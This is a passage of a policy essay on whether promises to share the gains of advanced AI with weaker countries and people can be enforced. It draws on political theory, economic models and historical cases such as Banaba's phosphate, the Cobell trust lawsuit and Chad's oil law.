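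If the benefits stopped, a country that joined on these terms could partly recover what it gave up by repealing its safety law or resuming its exports, so the United States would have some reason to keep sharing. A country that closed its own AI programme would be in a much weaker position. Closing it might still be wise. Clare and colleagues point out that a state could gain more from shared benefits than from a risky race it would probably lose, as long as the promise to share is credible.

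A promise to share the benefits of advanced AI with a state that stops training large models is hard to trust because the state has to act first. The provider can check fairly soon that the training has stopped, and the state's engineers then find jobs elsewhere. Most of the payment falls due only after the provider has built more powerful systems and these have earned a great deal of money. By then, the provider has long since received everything it wanted from the deal.

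In the earlier example, a state gives up a programme worth 80 in return for benefits worth 100. If a closed programme loses a quarter of its value every year, the state could restart something worth 60 after one year, but only about 19 after five. If most of the benefits were still to come at that point, a provider that wanted to give as little as possible could cut the remaining benefits to 20, and the state would do better to accept than to leave. So even if the provider never breaks off the deal, it can renegotiate until the state receives barely more than its programme would then be worth.

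The two sides could reduce this danger by trading in small steps, but the provider is reluctant to hand over many of the things a state would want early. Chips and model weights would still be valuable to the state if the deal collapsed, but they would also help it resume the race. Clare and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology with a lagging state leads it to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. A provider that worries about this will prefer to offer money or hosted access, which it can stop providing.

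### An international project and its outsiders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author presents as work in progress, describes a more detailed version of this exchange. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The United States would build it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project's model is Intelsat, the international body that ran communications satellites. Other countries, including China, could buy in as members.

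Countries that did not join the project would also receive benefits if they were in "good standing", which would require them not to train models above a certain size without the project's permission or launch cyberattacks on members. They could buy cheap but restricted access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would also set aside 10% of its equity for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. It would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

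If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, and 180 countries with seven billion people were in good standing, each country would get about $278 million from the half shared equally, plus about $7 per inhabitant. The Philippines, with roughly 115 million people, would receive $1.1 billion, or just under $10 a head. Malawi, which has fewer people, would receive about $20 a head. These sums would not replace anyone's wages, but a system that did most of the world's work might earn many times more than $1 trillion.

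Deciding whether a country is in good standing would be a "major decision", which needs two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them, and their combined 67% would be just enough to expel an outsider from the scheme without any other votes. The same majority could amend the treaty, including the rule that reserves the 10%. The United States alone could block a decision to let a country back in.

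Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, and the permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever came first. An outsider could therefore be negotiating those terms after it had given up its own programme and the members had built AGI.

The eight smaller founders have much better protection. The leaders of every founding country could switch off the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States. If the technology allows it, the founders would each hold a part of the encrypted models, and nobody could unlock them without two thirds of the founders. The note openly says that this is meant to stop the United States from taking over, and that several founders are included because they control essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan also has leverage, since it makes many of the most advanced chips, but it is left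 out to make Chinese participation more likely.

The note acknowledges that such a narrow membership is unjust to most of the world, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to keep AGI out of one country's sole control. Outsiders would gain indirectly if eight other democracies could stop an American government from misusing the technology. A country with no AI programme of its own gives up little by accepting the offer, and might otherwise get nothing. Accepting is much riskier for a country with a promising programme.

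### Frameworks and bargaining power

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published in December by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, was written with poorer countries in mind. It is meant to redistribute AI's economic gains, transfer technology along with the skills to use it, and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It includes the conditions that recipient states must meet before they are ready to take part. The abstract contains no penalty for a provider that stops sharing.

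Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that earlier international schemes rarely made the balance of power between providers and recipients more equal, and that AI benefit sharing is heading the same way. They expect the United States and China to use it much as they use foreign aid, to compete for influence. This competition puts recipients under pressure to choose a supplier, but it also gives them a second one to turn to if the first lets them down.

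Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to find "champions" who can make demands of the leading states. They suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and an important source of growth for Google. In return for access to its customers, India could demand access to frontier systems and help developing such systems locally. If it insisted on both, it would keep some local capability if a provider withdrew. But India might use its weight to get a good deal only for itself, leaving poorer countries such as Malawi no better off.

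The Philippines is a smaller market, but it could bargain with its neighbours in Southeast Asia, a region of nearly 700 million people. They would need to agree on what to ask for while the companies still depend on selling to them.

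## The argument that benefits are secure only if recipients can enforce them

The advice that the Philippines and its neighbours should bargain while AI companies still need their customers rests on a general argument about what makes a benefit secure. It has four steps:

1. A benefit is secure only if it does not depend on the giver's continuing goodwill.
2. Promisors keep their promises either out of goodwill or because breaking them would cost more.
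3. Advanced AI may remove the costs that outsiders can impose.
4. So recipients need power that the promisor cannot cancel.

The argument implies that people should prefer a small benefit they can enforce to a much larger one they cannot. If it is wrong, people who follow it may use their bargaining power to get votes and vetoes when they could have had more money.

### Living at another's mercy

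The philosopher Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that a person has a right to something only if society guarantees it against ordinary threats. A woman whose landlord happens to feed her does not thereby have a right to food. Shue thought that physical security and subsistence (food, clothing, shelter and so on) are basic rights, because nobody can enjoy any other right without them. He also counted some liberties as basic, and *Wrong about Rights*, a hostile review in *Reason*, identifies political participation as the main one. If a dictator feeds and protects all his subjects, they may live well, but they have no way to demand that he start again if he stops. On Shue's view, they depend on the dictator's favour even while he provides for them.

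Philip Pettit makes a similar point about freedom in *Republicanism* (1997), where he holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if he never does. He has illustrated this with Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband lets her have nearly everything she wants, but the law of the time gives him control over most of her life, so she has to keep him happy. A country that lived on payments from an American company might end up in the same position. Its newspapers might go easy on the company, and its diplomats might side with Washington, even if nobody had ever threatened to stop the money.

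"Secure" can therefore mean two things. If a company will in fact pay for forty years, its payments are secure in the sense that the money will arrive, but not in Pettit's sense, because the company could stop them whenever it liked. In Pettit's sense, the first step of the argument is true almost by definition. But the bookkeeper in Ohio may mostly want to know whether she will be able to pay her rent, and in that sense the first step is a prediction that could be false.

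A moral claim is also different from a means of enforcing it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) argues that everyone very probably has a claim to benefit materially from most advanced technologies, including AI, though developers also deserve a fair return. If so, a company that abandoned its benefit fund would wrong the bookkeeper as well as disappoint her. But her claim would help her only if it moved voters, judges or the company's own staff to act.

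People often rely on benefits they can't enforce, usually with good reason. British hospitals use blood from volunteers who can stop giving whenever they like. The hospitals can rely on this supply because it comes from many donors. If each of 1,000 donors has a one-in-ten chance of stopping this year, the blood service will lose about 100 and can recruit replacements. If a single donor with the same chance of stopping supplied all the blood, the hospitals would face a one-in-ten chance of having none. The few companies and governments that may hold advanced AI look more like the single donor.

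Some philosophers also doubt that any right is basic in Shue's sense. Yonehara (2021), in *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?*, discusses these critics, including Thomas Pogge, who offers a counterexample. Foreign residents are an awkward case for the claim about political participation. A German dentist in Zurich can't vote in Swiss national elections, but she owns her practice as securely as her Swiss neighbours own theirs. She is safe partly because Swiss voters support the courts she uses, and partly because Germany would object if Switzerland took her property. So a recipient can be secure without a vote if other people have power over the promisor and their reasons for using it also protect her. This is a real exception, but the dentist still depends on others, relying on Swiss voters instead of the goodwill of one ruler.

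### Why rulers gave away the vote

The best-known account of how a rich group can make a lasting promise to a poor one is Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that the rich men who ran European states in the nineteenth century let poorer people vote, even though those people would use their votes to tax them, because the rich feared a revolution and could not prevent one by promising money. Everyone knew that the payments would stop once the danger had passed.

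In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, because they cannot stay organised forever. In those years the rich can either hand over some money or extend the vote, and in other years they pay nothing.

Suppose a poor worker earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would add 6. A revolution would give her 14 a year from then on. If she values each year at 90% of the year before, a revolution is worth 140 to her, and receiving the full 16 every year would be worth 160. If a threat of revolution arises in only one year out of ten, the rich will pay in only one year out of ten. Their best offer is then worth about 111, so she would do better to revolt. If the rich give the poor the vote, the poor majority sets the tax every year, which is worth 160 to her, so she does not revolt.

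The result is different if the poor are better organised and can threaten a revolution in eight years out of ten. Occasional payments are then worth about 149 to the worker, so the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up power. In this example, they can do so only if the threat arises in more than about 63% of years. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

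So a recipient whose leverage will last can settle for payments, because it will be able to insist on them again, but one about to lose its leverage needs something that will remain once that leverage is gone. The model also implies that if AI made a revolution so hopeless that it was worth less to the worker than the 100 she gets from her wages alone, the rich would have no reason to offer her anything.

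This account has a fair amount of historical support. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Taxes in Britain rose from about 8% of national product in 1867, when many working men gained the vote, to nearly 19% in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, which preceded reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Rulers who had watched a neighbour fall were presumably more willing to compromise, though the order of events alone doesn't prove it.

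Other explanations give goodwill a larger role. Perhaps the Enlightenment changed the values of the rich, or rival groups among them wanted new supporters. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that both probably contributed, especially when women gained the vote. According to the University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, later research found that states had no means of collecting redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. The economists Tim Besley and Torsten Persson have suggested that this is because an elite may avoid building a tax system that others could later use against it. An AI company could likewise put off setting up a register of beneficiaries or a way to pay them, because a future government might use either to demand more.

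*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of how capitalism survives its crises, applies the same reasoning to the welfare state. The rich can commit themselves through pensions and unemployment pay that rise automatically in a recession, since they then do not have to decide each time whether to pay. The paper also suggests that the rich may misjudge how much people will put up with, and so face a revolt they thought they had prevented.

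A promise may also be kept because breaking it has become impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee and treat it as a separate method from making a breach costly. An example would be an AI system that could not help its owner attack another country. We can treat impossibility as an infinite cost, so it fits the second step of the argument fairly well. The more important question is whether goodwill alone could be enough to keep a promise.

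### How much goodwill would pay

A very rich promisor may need only a little goodwill to be generous by today's standards. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's spending brings the same gain in satisfaction, which they call logarithmic utility. Suppose that a promisor with income Y gives away g, and chooses g to make this as large as possible:

log(Y − g) + w × log(g)

Here w is the weight it puts on everyone else. If w is 0.01, doubling other people's spending pleases the promisor a hundredth as much as doubling its own. The best choice is

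g = wY / (1 + w)

which is just under 1% of its income. If the promisor gave less, another dollar would please it more in other people's hands than in its own.

Now suppose that AI raises world output tenfold, from $120 trillion to $1,200 trillion, and that the promisor receives nearly all of it. The promisor would then give away about $12 trillion a year. Shared among ten billion people, roughly the population the UN expects later this century, that is about $1,200 each, or about twice the present income per head in Malawi. The gift also grows with the promisor's income, whereas the payments in the repeated game stopped growing once the recipients' power to hurt the promisor stopped growing.

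This is the best argument for not worrying too much about enforcement, and it does not require an exceptionally generous promisor. But the figure depends heavily on how quickly the promisor loses interest in having more. The table varies only this rate and keeps the weight at 0.01.

| How the promisor's satisfaction grows | Share it gives away | Yearly gift per person |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly levels off (square root of spending) | 0.01% | $12 |
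| Same gain from each doubling (logarithm) | 1% | $1,200 |
| Quickly approaches a limit (minus one divided by spending) | 9% | $10,900 |

A founder who wants a comfortable life will soon run out of things to buy and will probably resemble the bottom row. A founder who wants to settle other planets, or a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, may find a use for almost any amount of money and resemble the top row.

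The calculation also assumes recipients have no other income. If everyone already had $500, the same promisor would give only about $690, and it would give nothing to anyone who had $1,200 or more. So this kind of goodwill works as a safety net for the very poor. It would help a family in Malawi a great deal, but the bookkeeper in Ohio might get nothing if she had a small pension.

The promisor also chooses who receives the benefits. If it shared the same $12 trillion only among Americans, each would get about $35,000, and the bookkeeper in Manila would get nothing.

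Outsiders cannot see the weight, so recipients would not learn how generous the promisor was until after the money was due. The weight can also change, which is the type shift problem. If a new leader had a weight of 0.001, the yearly gift would fall from $1,200 to $120, and the recipients could do nothing about it. A family that had left its farm because of the payments might be worse off than if it had never received them.

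Competition also makes it harder to be generous. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay everybody an income could fall behind one that did not. A promisor with no rivals can easily spare 1%, but nobody can stop it from changing its mind. One with close rivals faces more external checks but feels able to give away less. Sharing is therefore easiest for the promisor when recipients have the least protection.

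### The intelligence curse

The claim that AI may free its holders from outside pressure does not depend on anyone seizing power. In a series of essays, Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies look after ordinary people. People provide a return, through taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. If AI does nearly all the work, the return disappears. Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, which is the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies.

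Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools and the pupils later pay an extra $15 billion in tax. Even a selfish government would open the schools. If AI does most of the work and the extra tax falls to $1 billion, the government loses $9 billion. It will then keep the schools open only if voters insist or ministers care. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains its staff or pays for their health insurance.

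How much people benefit from their country's oil wealth can depend on politics. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had an autocrat who ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand in 1971 to nine by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 per thousand to 109, while the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

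Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which pushed Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to build welfare states. But Drago and Laine expect that a regime which gave in to such a threat could return to repression later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would let it spot or defeat most uprisings. Still, Omanis could not choose their ruler, and their benefits lasted for decades. This is evidence against the view that only voters can have reliable benefits, though it fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of a recurring threat of revolt.

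Norway is a happier exception, with an oil fund that holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, so its citizens already had the power to insist on a share. Drago and Laine therefore think that countries that grow rich from AI will need strong democratic institutions before the wealth arrives, or else economies in which people's work still matters.

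*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI systems, concludes that governments should pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But it overstates the parallel by listing Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's child mortality figures make that very hard to believe.

Drago and Laine also offer a way to check whether the curse has begun. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine would start to worry if rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies to a similar degree. A high figure would mean that a government had less to lose by ignoring voters, though it would not prove that the government had stopped listening to them.

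### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument beyond money. They say that governments and economies serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

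A government needs soldiers, police officers, clerks and judges, and these people can resist it. Officials can leak documents, judges can read a harsh law narrowly, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families also risks a mutiny. Machines would not have families in the crowd, and the government could own as many as it could afford. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to replace many of these workers with AI for ordinary reasons, because it would be cheaper and faster and rival countries would be doing the same.

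Elections could continue throughout, but politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws that few citizens understood, and citizens who paid little tax and did no essential work would be easier to ignore. The government would also lose less by taking away civil liberties. A company that had promised to share its profits could use some of them to influence the politicians who might have forced it to keep that promise.

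Kulveit and colleagues describe a process in which each firm and state hands over a little more work to AI because the others are doing so. This process does not depend on any company or country getting far ahead, so it is a serious problem for the hope that competition will protect recipients. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AI still needed human supervision, human work would keep much of its value, and workers could still use it to bargain. This is a fair objection to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it offers recipients little assurance if AI keeps advancing, which is when the benefits would be largest.

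### Rivals, courts and voters

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on holding AI agents liable for harm, accepts that AI systems may control a large part of the economy. But it says that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and could redistribute money to those who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people might keep the vote and still lose most of its effect.

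Pensioners are a good test of this disagreement. Most no longer work, yet American politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits, and Social Security and Medicare take up more than a third of federal spending. Voting alone seems to protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, today's pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and the police who would have to control pensioners' protests have parents of their own. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position.

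It is also uncertain whether one company or country will pull far ahead of its rivals. Patell and Guest note that to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which depends on many demanding technical conditions. Drago and Laine expect several powers to share the lead because they think robotics will progress slowly and some skills need data that AI systems cannot quickly generate.

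Events so far in 2026 fit this picture. The US government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so at least two companies had built systems that worried officials. Patell and Guest mention that the government had awarded military contracts, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A buyer with four suppliers can usually replace one that misbehaves. The American lead over other countries is larger, so foreign customers have much less choice.

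Patell and Guest point out that better AI can help its owner develop the next system, so a small lead today might grow. More basically, rivals don't necessarily protect recipients. Four companies may compete fiercely for a hospital's business while none has any reason to pay the bookkeeper whose job they have automated. If one company gave away 10% of its profits, investors might prefer the other three. Rivalry helps people who have something the rivals want, such as money, votes, data or land for data centres.

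Courts and elected officials are a better safeguard for now. The attorneys general of California and Delaware changed OpenAI's plans without owning any of it, and Congress could tax every AI company in the country. AI has not removed outside pressure in the United States as of 2026, but it could, and a recipient who accepts a forty-year promise has to allow for that danger.

### Kinds of enforcement power

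If recipients need some power of their own, the kind matters a lot. The table compares six kinds by who could remove each one and whether the harm it can do would grow as the promisor became richer.

| Power | Who could remove it | Does it grow with the promisor? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Whoever controls the state | Yes, if voters can tax profits |
| Veto | Whoever can amend the rules or safely ignore them | Yes, because blocked projects are worth more |
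| Legal claim | The legislature, or a government that ignores courts | Only if the claim is to a share and not a fixed sum |
| Ownership | The state by seizure, or the company by diluting the shares | Yes |
| Control of an input | The promisor, by finding a substitute | Yes, until it finds one |
| Ability to retaliate | The promisor, by building defences | Usually not |

Votes, vetoes, legal claims and shares all depend on people obeying the law. They can be very strong in a country with independent courts but are worth little elsewhere. They also let recipients do different things. Millions of voters can choose a tax rate, but a single voter can't recover a missed payment. A legal claim lets one person sue if a law or contract gives her the right, but only for what she was owed. A veto can stop a harmful project but is of little use against a promisor that does nothing.

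Control of an input does not depend on the law in the same way. A country that makes an essential part for AI chips can stop shipping it the week after a missed payment. But the other side will look for a substitute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for American security policy, calls dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips a critical vulnerability and urges Western countries to build guaranteed supply chains. This is sensible advice for Washington, since a blockade could be disastrous, but it would take away one of Taiwan's best reasons to expect other countries' help.

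The same document discusses how to give ordinary people leverage like that of workers who can withhold their labour. One way would be to give every citizen control over a small part of the country's computing power, which companies would have to rent. If a tenth of citizens refused to rent out their part, the companies would lose a tenth of their computing power, however rich they had become. This would restore something close to a strike, but the government would have to keep enforcing the scheme, and the companies might move their computers abroad. Many citizens would also want the rent too much to refuse it.

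Retaliation can enforce some promises but not others. Nuclear weapons may deter a conqueror, but not a company that stops paying dividends. Threats of smaller retaliation, such as tariffs or seizing a company's local offices, are more credible, but they work only while the promisor still has something to lose in the recipients' country.

Recipients can have more than one way to enforce a promise. The vote is much safer when voters also control an input to production, such as labor, because a ruler who cancelled an election would face a strike. Workers in the industrial age often had both. AI may take away the threat of a strike, so it may weaken the vote even if election laws stay the same.

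### When somebody takes the vote away

Acemoglu and Robinson's first model depends on the explicit assumption that the rich cannot take the vote back, but sometimes they can. French lawmakers removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850, and Louis Napoleon staged a coup the next year. So the vote is also a promise, and a critic can ask why anyone should trust it more than a pledge of money.

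In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson answered by adding coups to the model. The rich compare the taxes they would escape with the damage a coup would do. A coup is most likely during a recession, when there is less income to lose, and in very unequal countries, where voters want higher taxes. The paper's example is Argentina, which gave all men an effective vote in 1912 and then moved in and out of democracy until 1983.

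Suppose a rich man earns 200 a year and pays 10 of it in taxes that he would escape after a coup. With the same discount factor of 0.9, escaping them forever is worth 100. If a coup destroys 60% of a year's income, it costs him 120, so he does not support it. In a recession his income falls to 150 and his tax that year to 7.5. The coup now costs him 90 and saves him 97.5, so he supports it.

AI could make a coup much cheaper. If machines did the work and guarded the streets, there might be no strikes or mutinies, and the turmoil might destroy only 10% of a year's income. The coup would then cost him 20 in a normal year, and he would support it at once. Voters could prevent this by cutting his tax below 2 a year, but he would have to trust them never to raise it again, so the voters would have a commitment problem too.

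The vote is still harder to take away than a pledge. A company can drop its pledge at a board meeting, but taking away the vote by coup requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials, judges and broadcasters, any of whom might refuse. People also notice a coup, whereas they may not notice a change in the definition of profit. In long-established democracies, the rich seem to have given up on coups. These protections depend on a coup needing many people's help, so they would weaken if AI systems could do those people's jobs.

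### The version that holds up

Every power in the table could be removed by somebody. If benefits were secure only when recipients held power that the promisor could not cancel, nobody's benefits would ever have been secure, including those from Norway's oil fund. A more reasonable requirement is that the promisor would lose more than it gained by removing recipients' power, even after AI has made the promisor richer and harder to hurt.

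This version fits the cases that count against the original. The dentist in Zurich is safe because other people would punish anyone who robbed her. Omanis kept their benefits because the danger of revolt persisted. Goodwill also helps, because a promisor that cares somewhat about others sees less to gain from breaking its promise. But goodwill that nobody can observe should not be the only protection for people who would be ruined if it ran out. Drago and Laine advise people to worry about "the long-run stability of any arrangement where you have no power". That seems right for arrangements that people build their lives around, but too strict for a cheque with no conditions.

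The argument therefore matters most when a recipient gives something up, as the bookkeeper would if she stopped supporting a tax because Anthropic's fund exists. A state that closes its AI programme in return for a share of the profits should want an input, a stake or some other power that will keep its value after the programme closes.

This argument does not show that recipients must help decide how companies build AI. Shue's dictator fails his subjects because they cannot make him resume the rations, and a court that could order him to do so would solve the problem without giving them a seat in his cabinet. Having a say in a decision becomes important when the decision would make it easy to take away the recipients' power. Two examples are whether a government may replace most of its police officers and soldiers with machines, and whether a company may move its profits or data centres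 out of reach of the voters who tax it. The bookkeeper in Ohio might do more for her future income by voting on those questions than by joining an AI company's advisory panel.

The bookkeeper in Manila has no vote on what American police forces buy, but her government decides where to host data centres, whose models its hospitals use and whether to keep a second supplier. Each of those choices affects how much a foreign company or government would lose if it stopped sharing.

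## What happened to earlier promises made by stronger to weaker parties

Long before AI, governments and companies promised weaker groups a share of some new source of wealth, such as phosphate, oil or vaccines. Some of these groups could hold the promisor to its word by suing or voting, some had the backing of a powerful lender, and some controlled something the promisor needed. Others had no leverage except the risk that they would riot.

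### Phosphate held "in trust"

Banaba, which the British called Ocean Island, covers about two and a half square miles of the central Pacific. In 1900, when about 500 people lived there, a British company discovered that much of the island was phosphate, the raw material of fertiliser. The MP Sir Bernard Braine told Parliament that the company's agent tricked the islanders into signing away the mining rights for 999 years at £50 a year, payable in the company's own goods if it preferred (Hansard, 1979). Braine chaired the Banabans' campaign, so his account is partisan. But *Consuming Ocean Island* (Teaiwa, 2015), a history by a scholar of Banaban descent, also reports that the islanders received very little. Between 1900 and 1913 the company made over £1.75 million in profit and paid them less than £10,000, or under £6 for every £1,000.

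The islanders later received two promises. The first came in 1913, when the company agreed to replant worked-out land with coconuts and other food trees wherever possible. In 1920 the governments of Britain, Australia and New Zealand bought the mines and ran them through the British Phosphate Commissioners. The second promise was a colonial law of 1928 that provided for officials to hold royalties "in trust" for the islanders.

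The Banabans' main power was to refuse to sell more land, and they used it. By Braine's account, they asked for £5,000 an acre in the late 1920s, when an acre yielded about £40,000 of phosphate. Officials offered £150. The colony then used the 1928 law to take the land by force, and paid £150. Officials had told the islanders that a royalty above 10½ pence a ton would ruin the mine. Braine said the commissioners were meanwhile selling the phosphate to Australia for 150 pence a ton less than the nearest equivalent, a discount about fourteen times the royalty.

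Japan occupied Banaba during the Second World War, and many Banabans died. Afterwards the British moved the survivors to Rabi, an island in Fiji that officials had bought with the Banabans' own royalties. In 1947, less than two years after landing there, the Banabans signed away nearly all the remaining phosphate on fixed terms. They had no independent advice, and the High Commissioner had forbidden the official assigned to look after them to advise them.

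The Banabans eventually sued in London. The hearing took 206 days, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, spent another 13 viewing the island. In late 1976 he dismissed the claim for more royalties. According to a law report in The Times (1976), he held that when a government uses the word "trust", it may mean either an ordinary trust, whose beneficiaries can sue, or a duty of government, which courts do not enforce. He read the 1928 law as creating a duty of government, and added that such a duty on the colony's government did not automatically bind the government in London. Megarry was scathing about how officials had behaved in 1947, but that gave the Banabans no legal remedy.

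The promise to replant fared better in court. Megarry ruled that the commissioners had inherited the company's obligations along with its mines, so the company's 1913 promise still bound them more than sixty years later. But he would not order replanting and preferred damages, since the owners could use the money to replant if they wanted to. The islanders accepted A$1.25 million, though their writ had asked for more than $21.3 million if the court did not enforce the promise, according to The Fiji Times' *152 Years On*.

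The Banabans got eight times as much from the claim they had lost as from the one they had won. In May 1977 the Foreign Secretary, David Owen, offered them A$10 million from the three governments as a gift, without admitting liability. Hansard (1977) shows how uncomfortable MPs of several parties were about the affair, and their discomfort led to the offer.

Because the money was a gift, the governments could set its terms. The Banabans had to give up their appeal, and a minister refused to pay anything until they confirmed this unconditionally (Hansard, 1978). The governments offered interest on the money but stopped it at the end of 1978, while the islanders were still fighting a British plan to include Banaba in the new state of Kiribati. By July 1979 the Banabans had agreed to take the money, and Banaba had become part of Kiribati against their wishes.

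Braine put the total, including £1 million in aid, at under £9 million, and estimated that the three countries had gained £172 million from the phosphate in the money of the day. Hansard also records the ministers' reply that the Banabans had received over A$14 million in royalties since 1973 and that poorer islanders in the same colony had a claim on the phosphate too. That is a fair point about how to divide the revenue within the colony, but it does not justify selling the phosphate cheaply to farmers in Australia.

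Even when the stronger party pays, the recipients can lose control of the body that receives the money. Owen planned to preserve the A$10 million in a fund and pay its income to the Rabi Council of Leaders, which the islanders elected. In October 2026 Rabi had no elected council. Fiji Sun's *Banaban groups demand compulsory Rabi elections* (2026) reports that Fiji's government had appointed an administrator to run it alone, and that local groups were asking for compulsory elections, audited accounts and better protection of the island's trust assets. The administrator told the same newspaper, in *Karutake defends Rabi administrator appointment* (2026), that an earlier government had dissolved the council in 2013 and that his own appointment was legal.

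### Accounts that nobody could balance

A judge in the English legal tradition could have ruled differently from Megarry. Camilla Hughes, in *The Fiduciary Obligations of the Crown to Aborigines*, explains that American law firmly recognises a trust duty towards indigenous people, which goes back to 1831, and that Canadian courts have enforced a similar duty against the Crown. The largest test of the American duty was *Cobell v. Salazar*, a lawsuit over money the government was holding for individual Native Americans.

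The US government holds about 11 million acres in trust for individual Native Americans under a policy that began in the late nineteenth century. Ranchers, loggers and oil companies pay the government to use the land, and the government is supposed to pass the money on to the owners. Its records were so poor that it conceded it did not know how many accounts it was running or how much was in each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Indian Trust Fund Litigation* (2012). The Treasury had also let staff destroy old documents.

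Elouise Cobell and other account holders sued in 1996 to make the government account for the money. In 1999 Judge Royce Lamberth ruled that the government had broken its duty to them, and in September 2003 he ordered a full historical accounting under the court's supervision. A month later Congress passed a law relieving the Interior Department of any legal duty to carry one out before the end of 2004, unless Congress spelled out the duty sooner. Congress feared that the accounting could cost over $6 billion, and it later capped spending on it at $58 million a year.

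Congress was part of the government the account holders were suing, so the government had suspended its own obligation during the case. The appeals court accepted the suspension. When the suspension expired, Lamberth issued a similar order, and the appeals court overturned that too. In 2006 the court removed him from the case for bias, after he had called the department a relic of a racist government.

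His successor, James Robertson, ruled in 2008 that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress would provide. He awarded the account holders $455.6 million. They had asked for about $47 billion, most of it for the benefit they said the government had gained from keeping their money. In 2009 the appeals court rejected his finding that an accounting was impossible and called for the best one possible with limited funds. Congress could therefore still decide, through the funding it provided, how carefully the government would investigate its own debts.

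The two sides settled in December 2009 for $3.4 billion. Congress had to approve the deal, and the two sides extended the deadline eight times before it did so a year later. Objectors' appeals lasted until November 2012, the year after Cobell died. According to the Native American Rights Fund, about $1.5 billion was for 300,000 account holders, or some $5,000 each before legal fees. The other $1.9 billion was for buying small, divided plots from owners who wanted to sell, so that the land could go to their tribes.

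The account holders gave up most of their claims over past mismanagement in return for the settlement. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Cobell v. Salazar* (2012), one of them, Kimberly Craven, objected that the deal paid people to surrender their established right to a court order, but the judges upheld it. The settlement was more than seven times Robertson's award, though it also covered land claims that had not been before him. Independent judges and a right to sue clearly helped these recipients a lot, but the case took sixteen years and they never got the accounting they had sued for.

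### Chad's oil law

Chad's poor had little hope of suing their government, and the World Bank was supposed to make sure it kept its promises to them. In the late 1990s, a group of oil companies led by Exxon wanted to build a pipeline of about 1,000 kilometres from southern Chad to the coast of Cameroon. They wanted the Bank involved because its presence made either government less likely to seize the project. The Bank wanted assurance that the oil money would reach Chad's poor.

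Chad passed a law in 1999 that set out how it would spend its oil royalties and dividends. It would save 10% for future generations. Of the remainder, 80% would go to health, schools and other priorities, 15% to the general budget and 5% to the region that produced the oil. The companies would pay the money into an account in London, and a committee that included representatives of Chadian civil society had to approve the spending.

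Chad's oil began to flow in 2003. In December 2005 its parliament abolished the savings fund, doubled the share for the general budget and added security to the list of priorities. The World Bank suspended $124 million of loans in January 2006, and the London account froze. President Idriss Déby then threatened to stop the oil, at a time when prices were high and the companies had already built the pipeline. The Bank compromised in July and accepted Chad's promise to spend 70% of its budget on reducing poverty. In September 2008 Chad repaid the $65.7 million it still owed for the project, and the Bank withdrew. The Bank's own evaluators later concluded that the programme had failed in its main aim, reducing poverty.

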